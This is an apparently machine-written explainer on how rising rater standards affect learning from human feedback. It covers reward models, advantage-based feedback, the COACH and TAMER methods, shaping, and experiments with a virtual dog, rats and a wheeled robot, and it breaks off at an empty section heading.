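# Rising Rater Expectations in AI Training: Useful Curriculum or Inconsistent Reward?

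## How a rater's standard enters training, and the two views of a rising one

Many AI systems learn from ratings. A person, or another AI model standing in for a person, scores the system's output, gives it a thumbs up or down, or judges it better than an alternative. A training program then adjusts the system to produce more outputs like those that rated well. When people supply the judgments, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for good work, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary.

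Raters may expect more of a system as it improves, so an answer they praised in the first week can draw a complaint in the sixth. Researchers disagree about whether this helps the system learn. Some think the rising expectations act as a curriculum, while others think they make the reward inconsistent. Both views depend on how ratings change the system's behavior.

### From ratings to behavior

A learner's *policy* is its current way of choosing actions or writing answers. A *reward* is a number assigned to an action or answer, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. Because training needs far more rewards than people have time to give, developers usually use a *reward model*, a second network that learns from human ratings or comparisons to predict how good an output is.

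In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a simulated world and trained on a reward model's predictions. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. The program kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour.

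The same experiments show why raters have to keep giving judgments during training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned to satisfy just that part. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Raters therefore give judgments over a period long enough that their standards can change. In the language-model projects that Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks.

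A training program can use a rating once or keep it. In the simplest arrangement, the policy produces an output, a rater scores it, and the program updates the policy and discards the rating, so every update reflects the rater's current standard. *Stored ratings* are ratings of earlier outputs that the program uses again in later training. They save human labor, but each reflects the rater's standard at the time it was given. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observes that once the rule for giving rewards changes over time, a stored reward becomes "an artefact of the moment of collection".

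Both a reward model's predictions and the human comparisons it learns from can go out of date. *PEBBLE* (2021), which describes a robot-learning system, reused past experience to save on human feedback. It notes that this can make learning unstable, because old experience still carries the predictions of earlier reward models. The system therefore rescored all its stored experience each time it updated the reward model, which steadied learning and greatly improved performance. Rescoring doesn't change the human comparisons, which still reflect whatever standard people held when they made them.

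### Quality minus standard

A rating can be written as a subtraction:

r = q − c

Here r is the rating, q is the quality of the output, and c is the rater's *standard*, the quality the rater requires for a given rating. In this case that rating is zero, which separates praise from criticism.

Test designers have long used models of this family to separate good work from lenient marking. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people and 17 language models had graded from 1 to 5. In its model, the log-odds of a summary getting one grade rather than the grade below equal the summary's quality minus the rater's severity, the difficulty of the criterion and the difficulty of reaching that grade. Severity is therefore subtracted from the log-odds and not from the grade itself, so r = q −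 c is a simplification. Quality, q, also can't be observed directly, and the paper's estimates of it from human grades correlated only moderately, at about 0.37, with its estimates from AI grades.

Their model gives each rater one fixed severity. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) instead gives each rater a separate severity for every rating session, with each value likely to be close to the one before. In the simple equation, this means c changes over time.

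Suppose a rater judges three answers, of quality 4, 6 and 8, first with a standard of 5 and later with a standard of 7. On a yes/no scale, the rater approves any answer above the standard.

| Quality of answer | Rating, c = 5 | Rating, c = 7 | Yes/no, c = 5 | Yes/no, c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −3 | no | no |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | yes | no |
| 8 | +3 | +1 | yes | yes |

The middle answer goes from +1 to −1, even though the answer itself has not changed and is still two points better than the weakest and two points worse than the best.

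This is an *equal shift*, a change of standard that raises or lowers the ratings of all outputs by the same amount, in this case lowering them by 2. A rater who only says which of two answers is better would give the same judgments before and after the shift, because c cancels when you subtract one rating from another made under the same standard. Comparisons are the common practice in language-model training, according to Lambert. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently.

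A *stretch* changes the gaps between ratings but keeps the order of the outputs. It may still change which policy is best. If the rater grows stricter, especially about weak work, the ratings for outputs of quality 4, 6 and 8 might go from −1, +1 and +3 to −5, −1 and +1. A learner might be able to either write a safe answer of quality 6 every time or gamble, getting a 4 half the time and an 8 the other half. Under the old ratings, both options average +1. Under the new ones, the gamble averages −2 and the safe answer −1, so the learner now has a reason to choose the safe answer.

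After a *reordering*, the rater prefers outputs they previously judged worse. A rater who once rewarded thoroughness and now wants brevity may rank the 6 above the 8. No single value of c can reproduce that, because what counts as quality has changed.

Medical researchers have found the same distinctions in how patients rate their own health. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers a renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. The colic has changed what the person means by "worst pain imaginable". If the person now measures every pain against that new maximum, severe pains lose more points than mild ones, so the change is a stretch of the scale. Patients may also change how much weight they give to different parts of their lives, for instance by valuing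 friendships above physical ability after a disabling accident, and this can change how they rank outcomes.

On a yes/no scale, even an equal shift in the standard affects answers unequally. In the table, the standard rises by 2 for every answer, but only the middle one loses approval, because only its quality lies between the old and new cutoffs. In hate speech labeling, *Rating the Raters* (2026) similarly describes a severe rater as one who has a higher threshold for "hatefulness" and so applies the label less often.

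A real example comes from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of "X rather than Y" phrasing in papers on natural language processing. One of its annotators marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers as annoying in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labeled on a different day. The rate stayed flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the study treats such drift as raising the rate for all groups of items alike, so that it affects comparisons between groups less than it affects the absolute rates. Drift can still affect those comparisons, because a group with many borderline items will gain more "annoying" labels than a group with few.

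### A curriculum, or a contradiction

The curriculum view is based on the fact that no single cutoff suits a learner at every stage. Suppose a beginner's outputs are mostly 4s, with an occasional 6. A rater who requires a 7 rejects them all, so the learner gets no sign that the 6s are better. Lowering the standard to 5 fixes this, because only the 6s pass. Later, when the learner produces mostly 6s and an occasional 8, everything passes. Ratings have reached *saturation* when nearly all outputs get the same one and the learner can no longer tell from it what to change. Raising the standard to 7 separates the 8s from the 6s. Replacing pass/fail ratings with a five-point scale only delays saturation, because nearly all outputs eventually get the top grade.

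On this view, a rating describes an output relative to what the learner can already do. This is much like the *advantage* in reinforcement-learning theory, which measures how much better an action is than what the current policy achieves on average. Praising a 6 from a learner that writes 4s is therefore consistent with criticizing a 6 from a learner that writes 8s, because both push the learner to improve on its current level. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, value such feedback for "providing a direction for the learner to follow at all times".

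Animal trainers and psychologists do this deliberately and call it shaping. In the dog-training experiment in *The click is not the trick*, a dog first had to sit for one second to earn a reward. After three successes in a row the requirement rose by three seconds, and after two failures in a row it fell by three. Berardi, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically validating a computational model of automatic behavior shaping*, tried an automatic version on 54 students, who searched a blank screen for a hidden circle with a radius of 100 pixels. At first, any click within 400 pixels of the circle's center earned a pleasant tone. The rewarded zone shrank with each success, so a click on the same spot could earn the pleasant tone early in a trial and an unpleasant one later. The students learned fastest when the zone shrank quickly at first and slowly afterwards. They then needed 23.4 clicks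 on average, compared with 25.5 when it shrank steadily and 27.3 when it shrank slowly at first.

The experiment had no group with a fixed zone, so it compared ways of raising a standard but did not show how much raising it contributed. In the team's earlier computer simulations, however, shaping worked better than no shaping. The center of the target also stayed the same throughout a trial while the tolerance around it narrowed, so a closer click never became worse than a more distant one.

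According to the inconsistency view, a rising standard gives the learner conflicting ratings. If a training program receives +1 and −1 for the same answer, with no record of the standard behind each, no single score fits both. With equal numbers of each, the best single prediction is 0, a rating that nobody gave. Stored ratings can also reverse the order of two answers. If an answer of quality 6 earned +1 in the early period and an answer of quality 7 earned 0 in the later one, a reward model that fits both ratings will score the worse answer higher, although the rater would have preferred the better one on any given day.

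Fresh ratings do not remove the difficulty. Suppose the policy has learned to write 6s because they earned praise. If the rater's standard rises to 7 as the policy improves, every 6 now earns −1. A method that takes the ratings at face value will then discourage the answers it previously reinforced. Because a 4 also earns −1, the ratings don't steer the policy toward 8 rather than 4 until it happens to write an 8.

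This worry has some theoretical support. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume a stationary reward, in which the same behavior in the same situation always earns the same amount on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that RLHF breaks this assumption whenever developers update the reward model during training. There is also some experimental support. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 algorithm that used a trainer's feedback, +0.5 or −0.5, directly as its reward. The algorithm learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones when the feedback became inconsistent. This evidence is less specific, because a steadily rising standard is only one of many possible causes of inconsistency.

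### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about rising standards often don't distinguish between whether the standard changed, whether it should have, and whether the learning method can handle the change.

Ratings alone cannot show that a standard has moved. If every answer improves by two points while the standard rises by two, the ratings stay the same, as they would if neither had changed. Detecting a change requires an *anchor*, a fixed example or criterion reused so that ratings from different times can be compared. Even with an anchor, the evidence may be thin. The annotator whose "annoying" rate nearly doubled also labeled 80 items twice without being told. Two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, too few to show whether the standard had moved. Another option is to ask people to rate the past again. Vanier and colleagues recount a 1979 study in which participants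 called themselves more dogmatic after a program meant to reduce dogmatism, though in interviews they considered it beneficial. The researchers suspected that the participants' idea of dogmatism had changed, and proposed having people rate their earlier selves again from the later viewpoint. That method relies on memory, which introduces its own errors.

Whether the standard should have moved depends on what the ratings are for. The dog trainer raises the requirement according to a plan, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. A tired annotator and an expert who has just noticed a flaw common to all the earlier answers may lower their ratings by the same amount, and a reader couldn't tell the two cases apart from the ratings alone. An annotator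 may also have no settled preference for the rating to reflect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels express stable preferences, some express weak ones that depend on context, and some express none.

The effect of a rising standard depends on how robust the learning method is as well as on how well the rise is judged, so even a well-judged rise can harm a fragile method. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from recent behavior, because they expected their reward model to change during training. Bahrpeyma notes that such methods avoid the trouble with stored rewards but still have to learn from a reward that changes. A method might also make use of the change. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) studied programs that infer what people want from watching them act, a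 different task from learning from ratings. In several settings, people who were still learning revealed more about their goals than people whose behavior stayed fixed. A program that assumed fixed behavior did badly with these learners, while one that allowed for learning did well in most cases, even when it had the details of the learning process wrong.

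## A virtual dog praised and then scolded for the same step

In early studies of robot teaching, trainers gave less feedback as their learners improved. The trainers may have come to expect good behavior, or they may just have been tired. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people would punish an action that they would have praised in a worse learner, which tiredness wouldn't explain.

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated each step with a slider. Its labels included praise and treats on the reward side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the punishment side. The researchers converted the slider's position to a number from −50 to 50, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

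Participants first learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles. Alright dogs avoided them but set off to the left and took a needlessly long route. Good dogs took the shortest safe route. Each participant then trained the dog for three episodes, all starting from the same tile. The researchers had programmed every step in advance, so the feedback had no effect. In the first two episodes, the dog was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third, it always took the alright route, and the researchers compared how the three groups rated its first step.

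| Dog's behavior in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while those who had watched an alright or good dog tended to punish it. The bad group differed from each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The alright and good groups did not differ reliably, and feedback was reliably below zero in both. The evidence that the bad group praised the step is weaker, since it passed a one-sided test (Z = 1.71, p < 0.05) but would have missed the usual threshold in a two-sided one. The mean in the bad group is also far below the median, which means some participants punished even a dog that had just improved.

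The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but its means, standard deviations and test statistics suggest small groups of very roughly 15 to 20 people each. Nobody rated the step after both bad and good behavior, so the comparison is between different people. It shows that a rating depends on what the learner did before, but not how one person's standard changes over a long period of training.

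### Feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, which they define as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the learner might take in that situation, weighted by how often it takes them. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) has the same form as r = q − c, with the learner's average performance as the standard.

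Suppose a learner can choose among three actions with values 2, 5 and 9. If it nearly always takes the worst one, V is about 2 and the middle action has an advantage of about +3. If it nearly always takes the best one, V is about 9 and the middle action has an advantage of about −4.

| What the learner nearly always does | V | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
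|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 2 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
| Middle action | 5 | −3 | 0 | +4 |
| Best action | 9 | −7 | −4 | 0 |

Both ratings of the middle action help the learner. The +3 draws it away from the worst action, and the −4 discourages it from slipping back once it has found the best one. The best action has the highest rating in every row, and the gaps between the ratings are always 3 and 4. As the learner improves, the ratings of all three actions therefore fall by the same amount.

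This works neatly because the action values stay at 2, 5 and 9. In MacGlashan and colleagues' version of the argument, the learner already behaves optimally in every other situation. If it were still improving elsewhere, actions leading to those situations would gain value, and the gaps between the three values could change.

Animal trainers and behavior therapists learn three ways of adjusting feedback to the learner, and the advantage reproduces all of them:

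- *Differential feedback* means giving stronger feedback for larger improvements or deteriorations. When the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the best one earns +7 and the middle one only +3.
- *Diminishing returns* means praising a good action less as the learner adopts it. If the learner takes the best action with probability p and otherwise the worst, the best action's advantage is 7(1 − p). It falls from 6.3 when p is 0.1 to 0.7 when p is 0.9.
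- *Policy shaping* means rewarding an imperfect action while it is an improvement and punishing it afterwards, as with the middle action.

Diminishing returns also let the trainer gradually stop giving feedback. Once the policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so the learner gets a rating of zero for doing the task right and negative ratings for anything worse.

### Why an equal shift cancels out

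A policy-gradient method can learn from such feedback without knowing the rater's standard. After the learner takes action a in situation s and receives feedback f, the method changes the policy's parameters in proportion to f × ∇ log π(a|s). Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that changes the parameters to make that choice more likely. Negative feedback moves the parameters the opposite way.

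Now suppose the rater subtracts an amount b(s) from the rating of every action in that situation. This is a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on which action the learner took. To find its average effect on learning, weight each action by its probability:

Σₐ π(a|s) · b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s)

= b(s) · ∇ Σₐ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probability cancels in the sum because ∇ log π is ∇π divided by π. The sum is zero because the action probabilities add up to 1 for any parameter values.

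Suppose the learner takes two actions, worth 2 and 9, equally often. With no baseline, their ratings are +2 and +9, so both actions are encouraged, the better one by 7 more. If a very demanding rater subtracts a baseline of 14, the ratings become −12 and −5. Both actions are now discouraged, but the worse one still rates 7 lower. With only two actions, discouraging one makes the other more likely, so the policy moves toward the better action by the same amount on average in both cases. If the learner rarely takes one of the actions, each rating of it moves the policy further, which makes up for the rarity.

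An equal shift therefore does no harm on average when the program uses each rating once, on an output from the current policy. This partly answers the worry that raters with rising standards punish behavior they once taught. A learner can receive only negative ratings and still move in the right direction, as long as worse actions receive more negative ones. However, a baseline far from the learner's actual performance makes individual updates larger and more erratic, so learning may be slower and less steady.

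The rater doesn't need to know the learner's exact average either. Giving a true advantage would require seeing the learner's policy, but in practice people estimate the policy by watching the learner act. If their resulting estimate of the average is off by the same amount for every action in a situation, that error cancels too.

The cancellation fails if the program stores ratings and reuses them later. It might keep a +3 that the middle action earned early in training and a 0 that the best action earned at the end. The rater subtracted 2 from the middle action's value and 9 from the best action's, so the amount subtracted is no longer a baseline.

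The derivation subtracts the baseline from the action's long-run value. In tasks with many steps, subtracting the same amount from the reward for every step instead can change which behavior earns the most. Suppose a dog can reach the goal in four steps or six. At +1 per step, the long route earns 6 and the short one 4. If the rater lowers every rating by 2, the long route earns −6 and the short one −4, so the short route is now better. A language model that receives one rating for a complete answer does not have this problem.

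People often give feedback on individual steps that would mislead a learner trying to maximize its total reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of an owner who hands a dog a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. A dog that wanted as many biscuits as possible would walk back and forth along the path and never go in. In three sets of experiments, people were strongly inclined to use rewards and punishments to signal which actions were right rather than to give the learner something to accumulate.

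MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH, a learning method that puts a person's feedback directly into the policy-gradient update, and used it to train a physical robot. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined how COACH handles tasks with many steps. In these tasks, the program also uses each rating to adjust the actions that came before it. This does no harm on average if the ratings are advantages, because an advantage compares an action with the learner's own average performance, so the ratings of later steps average out to zero.

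They found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy when earlier rewards are worth more, because its updates ignore this discounting. They proved that, with discounting added, the method converges for three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward for each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the step was correct, and the advantage. The method might still stop at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different policy would be better. The proofs also assume that the trainer uses one kind of feedback consistently, which the dog's raters may not have done.

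### Where the raters departed from the advantage

If participants had reported the advantage, people who had just seen the alright route twice would have rated it about 0 the third time. Their average rating was −18.3. People who had watched a good dog should have rated the route lowest, because their dog had become worse, yet their average was −10.8. The difference between the two groups may be noise, but the negative rating for unchanged behavior is hard to dismiss.

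One explanation is that participants compared the dog's behavior with the ideal route as well as with its past behavior. They knew it was supposed to take the fastest safe path, and the alright route was slower. This would fit the finding that people use feedback to signal correctness. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, similarly argue that feedback from another person works best when the learner treats it as information about an action's value. But correctness alone doesn't explain the praise from the bad group, because a rater who cared only about correctness would punish the alright route whatever the dog had done before.

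A mixture fits better. If raters took off about 18 points for an imperfect step and added about 28 when it was an improvement, this would produce the averages for the bad and alright groups. A dog that had got worse should then score below −18, but the good group's average was milder. Raters may have ignored deterioration, or that average may have been a chance result.

Raters may also have been punishing a lack of progress. Those in the alright group had already had two episodes to correct the detour, and the dog took it again. If they expected the dog to learn from their feedback, they would have wanted it to do somewhat better than before. This could also explain the milder ratings in the good group, where the detour was a first mistake by a dog with a good record. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment recorded raters' slider positions but not their reasons.

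The effect of such punishment on learning depends on which actions it applies to. If a learner nearly always chooses the middle of three actions, the advantages are −3, 0 and +4. An impatient rater who expects 4 points of progress might subtract 4 from all three, giving −7, −4 and 0. The subtraction acts as a baseline and cancels out, because the gaps between the actions are unchanged.

But the rater might subtract 4 only when the learner repeats itself. The worst, middle and best actions would then score −3, −4 and +4, which ranks the worst above the middle one. A learner that hasn't yet discovered the best action would move back toward the worst one, at least until that became its new habit. The rater would be teaching it to change its behavior, even for the worse. In the dog experiment, every participant rated the same alright step in the final episode, so the results can't show whether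 they would have rated a new mistake as harshly.

### Shaping by successive approximation

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who introduced shaping, described how to teach a pigeon to peck a particular spot. The trainer first feeds the bird for turning slightly toward the spot, then only for moving toward it. Next the bird must get closer and closer to the spot to be fed, then move its head forward, and finally touch the spot with its beak. Psychologists call this reinforcing *successive approximations*.

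A pigeon might never peck the spot by chance. Rewarding a rough approximation makes it more common, and some of its variations will come closer to the goal. The trainer then rewards only those.

Someone still has to decide when to raise the requirement. Berardi and colleagues note that coaches and counselors typically master this as an art. *Percentile schedules*, which the psychologist John Platt began developing in the early 1970s, replace that judgment with a calculation. The trainer keeps a record of the last m responses and rewards a new one if it beats the k-th lowest of them, where

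k = (m + 1)(1 − w)

and w is the fraction of responses the trainer wants to reward. With a record of 19 responses and a reward rate of 0.25, k = 20 × 0.75 = 15, so a response has to beat the 15th lowest of the last 19.

The formula works because 19 past responses divide the scale into 20 intervals. If behavior is steady, the next response is equally likely to land in any of them. Five of the intervals lie above the 15th lowest response, so the next response has a 5 in 20 chance of earning a reward. As new responses fill the record, the requirement rises if the learner is improving and falls if it is getting worse. This keeps the reward rate at about one response in four, which prevents saturation. Some methods for training language models similarly score each answer relative to others written for the same prompt.

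In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka recommended these schedules for use outside the laboratory because they make training consistent across trainers and occasions while still adapting to the individual. A short record gives only a crude estimate of the percentile, but a long one includes behavior the learner no longer shows. A study in an educational setting compared how long each of four students stayed engaged in a task during a baseline period and under a percentile schedule. The schedule was most effective with a relatively large record of 20 observations. The study had few students and reported no comparison with a fixed requirement, so it shows little about whether a moving standard is better than a constant one.

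### Rats that worked harder for less food

An experiment with 30 rats gives stronger evidence that learners will follow a moving requirement. Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, gave each rat two levers. The rat pressed the left lever as many times as it liked and then ended the trial by pressing the right one. At first, a random one in three trials earned a food pellet, regardless of the number of left presses. Most rats pressed the left lever about three times per trial.

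The researchers then set a target of 12 left presses. They compared each run with those from the last 24 trials that had missed the target in the same direction, and gave food if the new run was closer to 12 than about two-thirds of them. A run of five could therefore earn food early in training and nothing later. The overall chance of food stayed at about one in three.

Within roughly 20 sessions, the average run rose to just over ten presses. Of the 30 rats, 29 came to make runs near the target. They still got food on about a third of trials, but each trial took far more presses. Some rats pressed faster, but seldom fast enough to make up for the longer runs, so most got food more slowly than before. For about 15 sessions, one rat pressed the left lever only once on nearly every trial and got food at a high rate. It then began to follow the requirement, and its rate of food fell by almost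 two-thirds.

The exception was a rat, Subject 56. Its runs reached about 12 after ten sessions, and its food rate fell sharply. The runs then shortened, lengthened again for a while, and returned to nearly their original length, which restored the food.

Galbicka and colleagues conclude that the rats were responding to which of their recent runs had brought food, something that theories based only on overall reward can't explain. The result also exposes a weakness in any standard that adjusts to the learner's performance. Under a percentile schedule, improvement doesn't increase the share of attempts that earn a reward. A learner that compares its recent actions will improve anyway, but one that plans for total reward may have no reason to, and in this experiment it would have kept its runs short. Subject 56 ended up with short runs, although the data don't show that it had weighed the totals.

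### When the requirement rises too fast

If the requirement is beyond anything the learner currently does, every response fails, and the identical ratings cancel out like any other baseline. Rewarding only personal bests can make rewards almost as scarce, though the rule sounds modest. In the percentile formula, requiring a response to beat all m past responses means setting k equal to m, which gives a reward rate of 1/(m + 1). For a learner whose performance has leveled off, that is one response in 20 after 19 attempts and one in 100 after 99. Teachers who use personal bests to build students' speed at a skill have found that rewards become very scarce unless they make exceptions.

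A short period without reward can be useful. Animals that stop getting food for a familiar action often try many variations, and the trainer can reward one that comes closer to the goal. But if none meets the new requirement, the animal may fall back on older habits. The animal trainers Marian and Keller Breland taught a raccoon to put a coin in a box for food. When they required two coins, it rubbed them together as if washing food and never learned the new task. A gentler increase might not have helped, because the raccoon's instinctive food handling was interfering with the training.

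In Berardi and colleagues' hidden-circle experiment, narrowing the rewarded zone quickly at first worked best, but it also risked leaving people unable to earn any reward. The zone didn't shrink further while a participant kept missing, which limited this risk, but it also never widened. Berardi and colleagues acknowledge that this would be a drawback when helping people exercise or stop smoking, because they often relapse and may need an easier requirement for a while.

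## A robot that unlearned a behavior after being rewarded for it

The policy-gradient method can handle an equal shift, but other methods may not. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot with both COACH and an older method, TAMER, and found that the two learners can respond in opposite ways to the same praise.

### Two ways to use a rating

TAMER is short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, designed it for people who can't program but can press one button for good behavior and another for bad. The program learns to predict the rating that a person would give each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. After each rating, it moves its prediction part of the way toward that rating:

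new prediction = old prediction + α × (rating − old prediction)

The step size α is a fraction that sets how far the prediction moves. TAMER predicts only the next rating, not the ratings that later actions might earn, because Knox and Stone assume that trainers already consider long-term consequences. In their first test, people taught TAMER to play Tetris, and it cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. The strongest self-taught programs in the comparison eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but played at random for their first 100 games or more.

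COACH puts each rating f directly into the policy-gradient update, α × f × ∇ log π(a|s), rather than predicting ratings. A positive rating therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Neither COACH nor the original TAMER updates when the trainer gives no feedback, but they treat positive ratings differently. In COACH, any rating above zero encourages the action. TAMER predicts the trainer's rating, and a new rating raises that prediction only if it is higher than the prediction. If TAMER predicts a 6 and the trainer gives a 1, the prediction falls.

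### Five behaviors on a TurtleBot

The robot was a TurtleBot, a wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it moved forward or backward, turned left or right, or did nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, tried to teach the robot five behaviors involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, using a game controller to give ratings of +1, +4 or −1.

| Behavior | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
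|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach the ball when far from it, back away when near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when near it, turn away when far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder | Learned | Failed |
| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

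With COACH, each behavior took less than two minutes to train, including the time the trainer spent checking that it worked. The trainer used both differential feedback and diminishing returns.

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, and the robot takes several more actions in that time. COACH therefore applied each rating to the action from six steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before it. The weight halved about every half second for ratings of +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so a single +4 rating could reinforce everything the robot had done in a session.

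The trainer taught the last two behaviors in parts. For "alternate", the robot first learned to approach the ball and then turn away, with only the ball in view. It then learned to do the same with only the cylinder. With both objects present, the two behaviors should have combined to send it back and forth. But with TAMER, the robot lost some of what it had learned about the ball while training on the cylinder, and drifted off course. It also tended to lose earlier learning in the other tasks with TAMER, so the trainer had to repeat the feedback.

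The failure on "cylinder navigation" had a different cause. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4 to reinforce the whole route. TAMER credits a reward only to actions from the last fraction of a second, so it couldn't learn the route this way. So only the failure on "alternate" is relevant to whether a learner can handle changing feedback.

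### How a small reward became a penalty

MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that TAMER forgot because it treats every rating as an example of one fixed reward function. To show the problem, they devised a task in which it consistently unlearned a behavior. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present, and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. Training went as follows:

1. With only the ball in view, the trainer gave many rapid rewards for staying still, which added up to a large reward.
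2. With only the cylinder in view, the trainer taught the robot to move forward.
3. The trainer put both objects in view, and the robot correctly stayed still.
4. The trainer gave one ordinary reward for staying, and the robot moved forward.

For example, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicts a rating of 6 for staying and 4 for moving, so the robot stays. The trainer then rates staying at 1, and the step size is 0.5. The new prediction for staying is 6 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = 3.5, which is less than 4, so the robot moves. A smaller step size would only delay the problem. At 0.1, the robot would move after five ratings of 1.

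COACH would respond differently. If its preferences for staying and moving were also 6 and 4, it would stay about 88% of the time under a common formula for turning preferences into probabilities. With the same step size of 0.5, a rating of 1 would raise this to about 89%. Weak praise would therefore still reinforce staying, but a rating of −1 from a stricter trainer would make COACH, too, less likely to stay.

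The trainer still wanted the robot to stay and rewarded it for doing so, but a weaker reward can act as a penalty when a learner treats ratings as measurements on a fixed scale. A trainer who gradually reduced rewards could therefore make TAMER abandon a behavior it had just mastered.

This resembles the problem with stored ratings, because TAMER's predictions preserve the old standard even if it doesn't keep the old ratings. After the small reward, its prediction for staying partly reflects the new, stricter standard, while its prediction for moving still reflects the old one. The program then compares the two as if the same standard applied to both.

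In 2008, Knox and Stone had already noted that trainers' standards rise as performance improves, which makes human rewards "moving targets", and called for learning methods that give recent ratings more weight. Such weighting helps a learner adapt to a new standard, but only for actions the trainer has rated again.

In the made-up example, suppose the trainer now rates every stay at +1 and every move at −1, an equal shift of 5 points below the original predictions. When the robot wrongly moves, the −1 lowers the prediction for moving from 4 to 1.5, so the robot stays again. Three more ratings of +1 bring the prediction for staying down to about 1.3, and the robot moves a second time. Another −1 lowers the prediction for moving to 0.25. From then on the robot stays, because the prediction for staying never falls below 1. TAMER recovers from the shift after two mistakes, but the robot could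 keep making them if the standard kept rising.

### How far the robot evidence goes

The TurtleBot results are qualitative. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many times they tried each behavior or how often the robot succeeded. They had invented COACH, and one of them was the only trainer. The arithmetic behind the unlearning follows from TAMER's update rule, but the trials can't show how often unlearning would be a problem for ordinary trainers.

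In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to teach another robot, Nexi, five behaviors, such as keeping a conversational distance from an object. The trainer was also an author. Teaching Nexi to go to the object took about 27 minutes of active training, which isn't comparable with COACH's two minutes because each of Nexi's actions lasted 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Several early sessions failed, mostly because the trainer misunderstood what the robot was doing or could sense. The trainer taught each behavior separately and didn't build any of them up from parts.

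Nexi's version of TAMER would also soften the effect of one weak reward, because it predicted ratings by averaging those from the most similar earlier situations. If three of those ratings for staying were 6 and the fourth was 1, the average would be 4.75, still higher than the 4 for moving. Many weak rewards would eventually bring the average down, so averaging slows unlearning but doesn't prevent it.

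MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulated grid, where a program gave the feedback. When the feedback equaled the learner's advantage, COACH did best. TAMER did very badly at first, and although its typical run caught up after about ten episodes, 29% of its runs failed to improve in 100 episodes. When the feedback instead marked correct actions in a fixed way, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

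These results suggest that TAMER suits fixed ratings better than changing ones, but they don't reproduce the robot's failure. The simulation used a simplified TAMER that added each rating to a running total, so even a small reward would have raised the value of staying. A running total can also cause a different error, because an action praised early keeps that credit until enough criticism cancels it.

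### Feedback that tapers off

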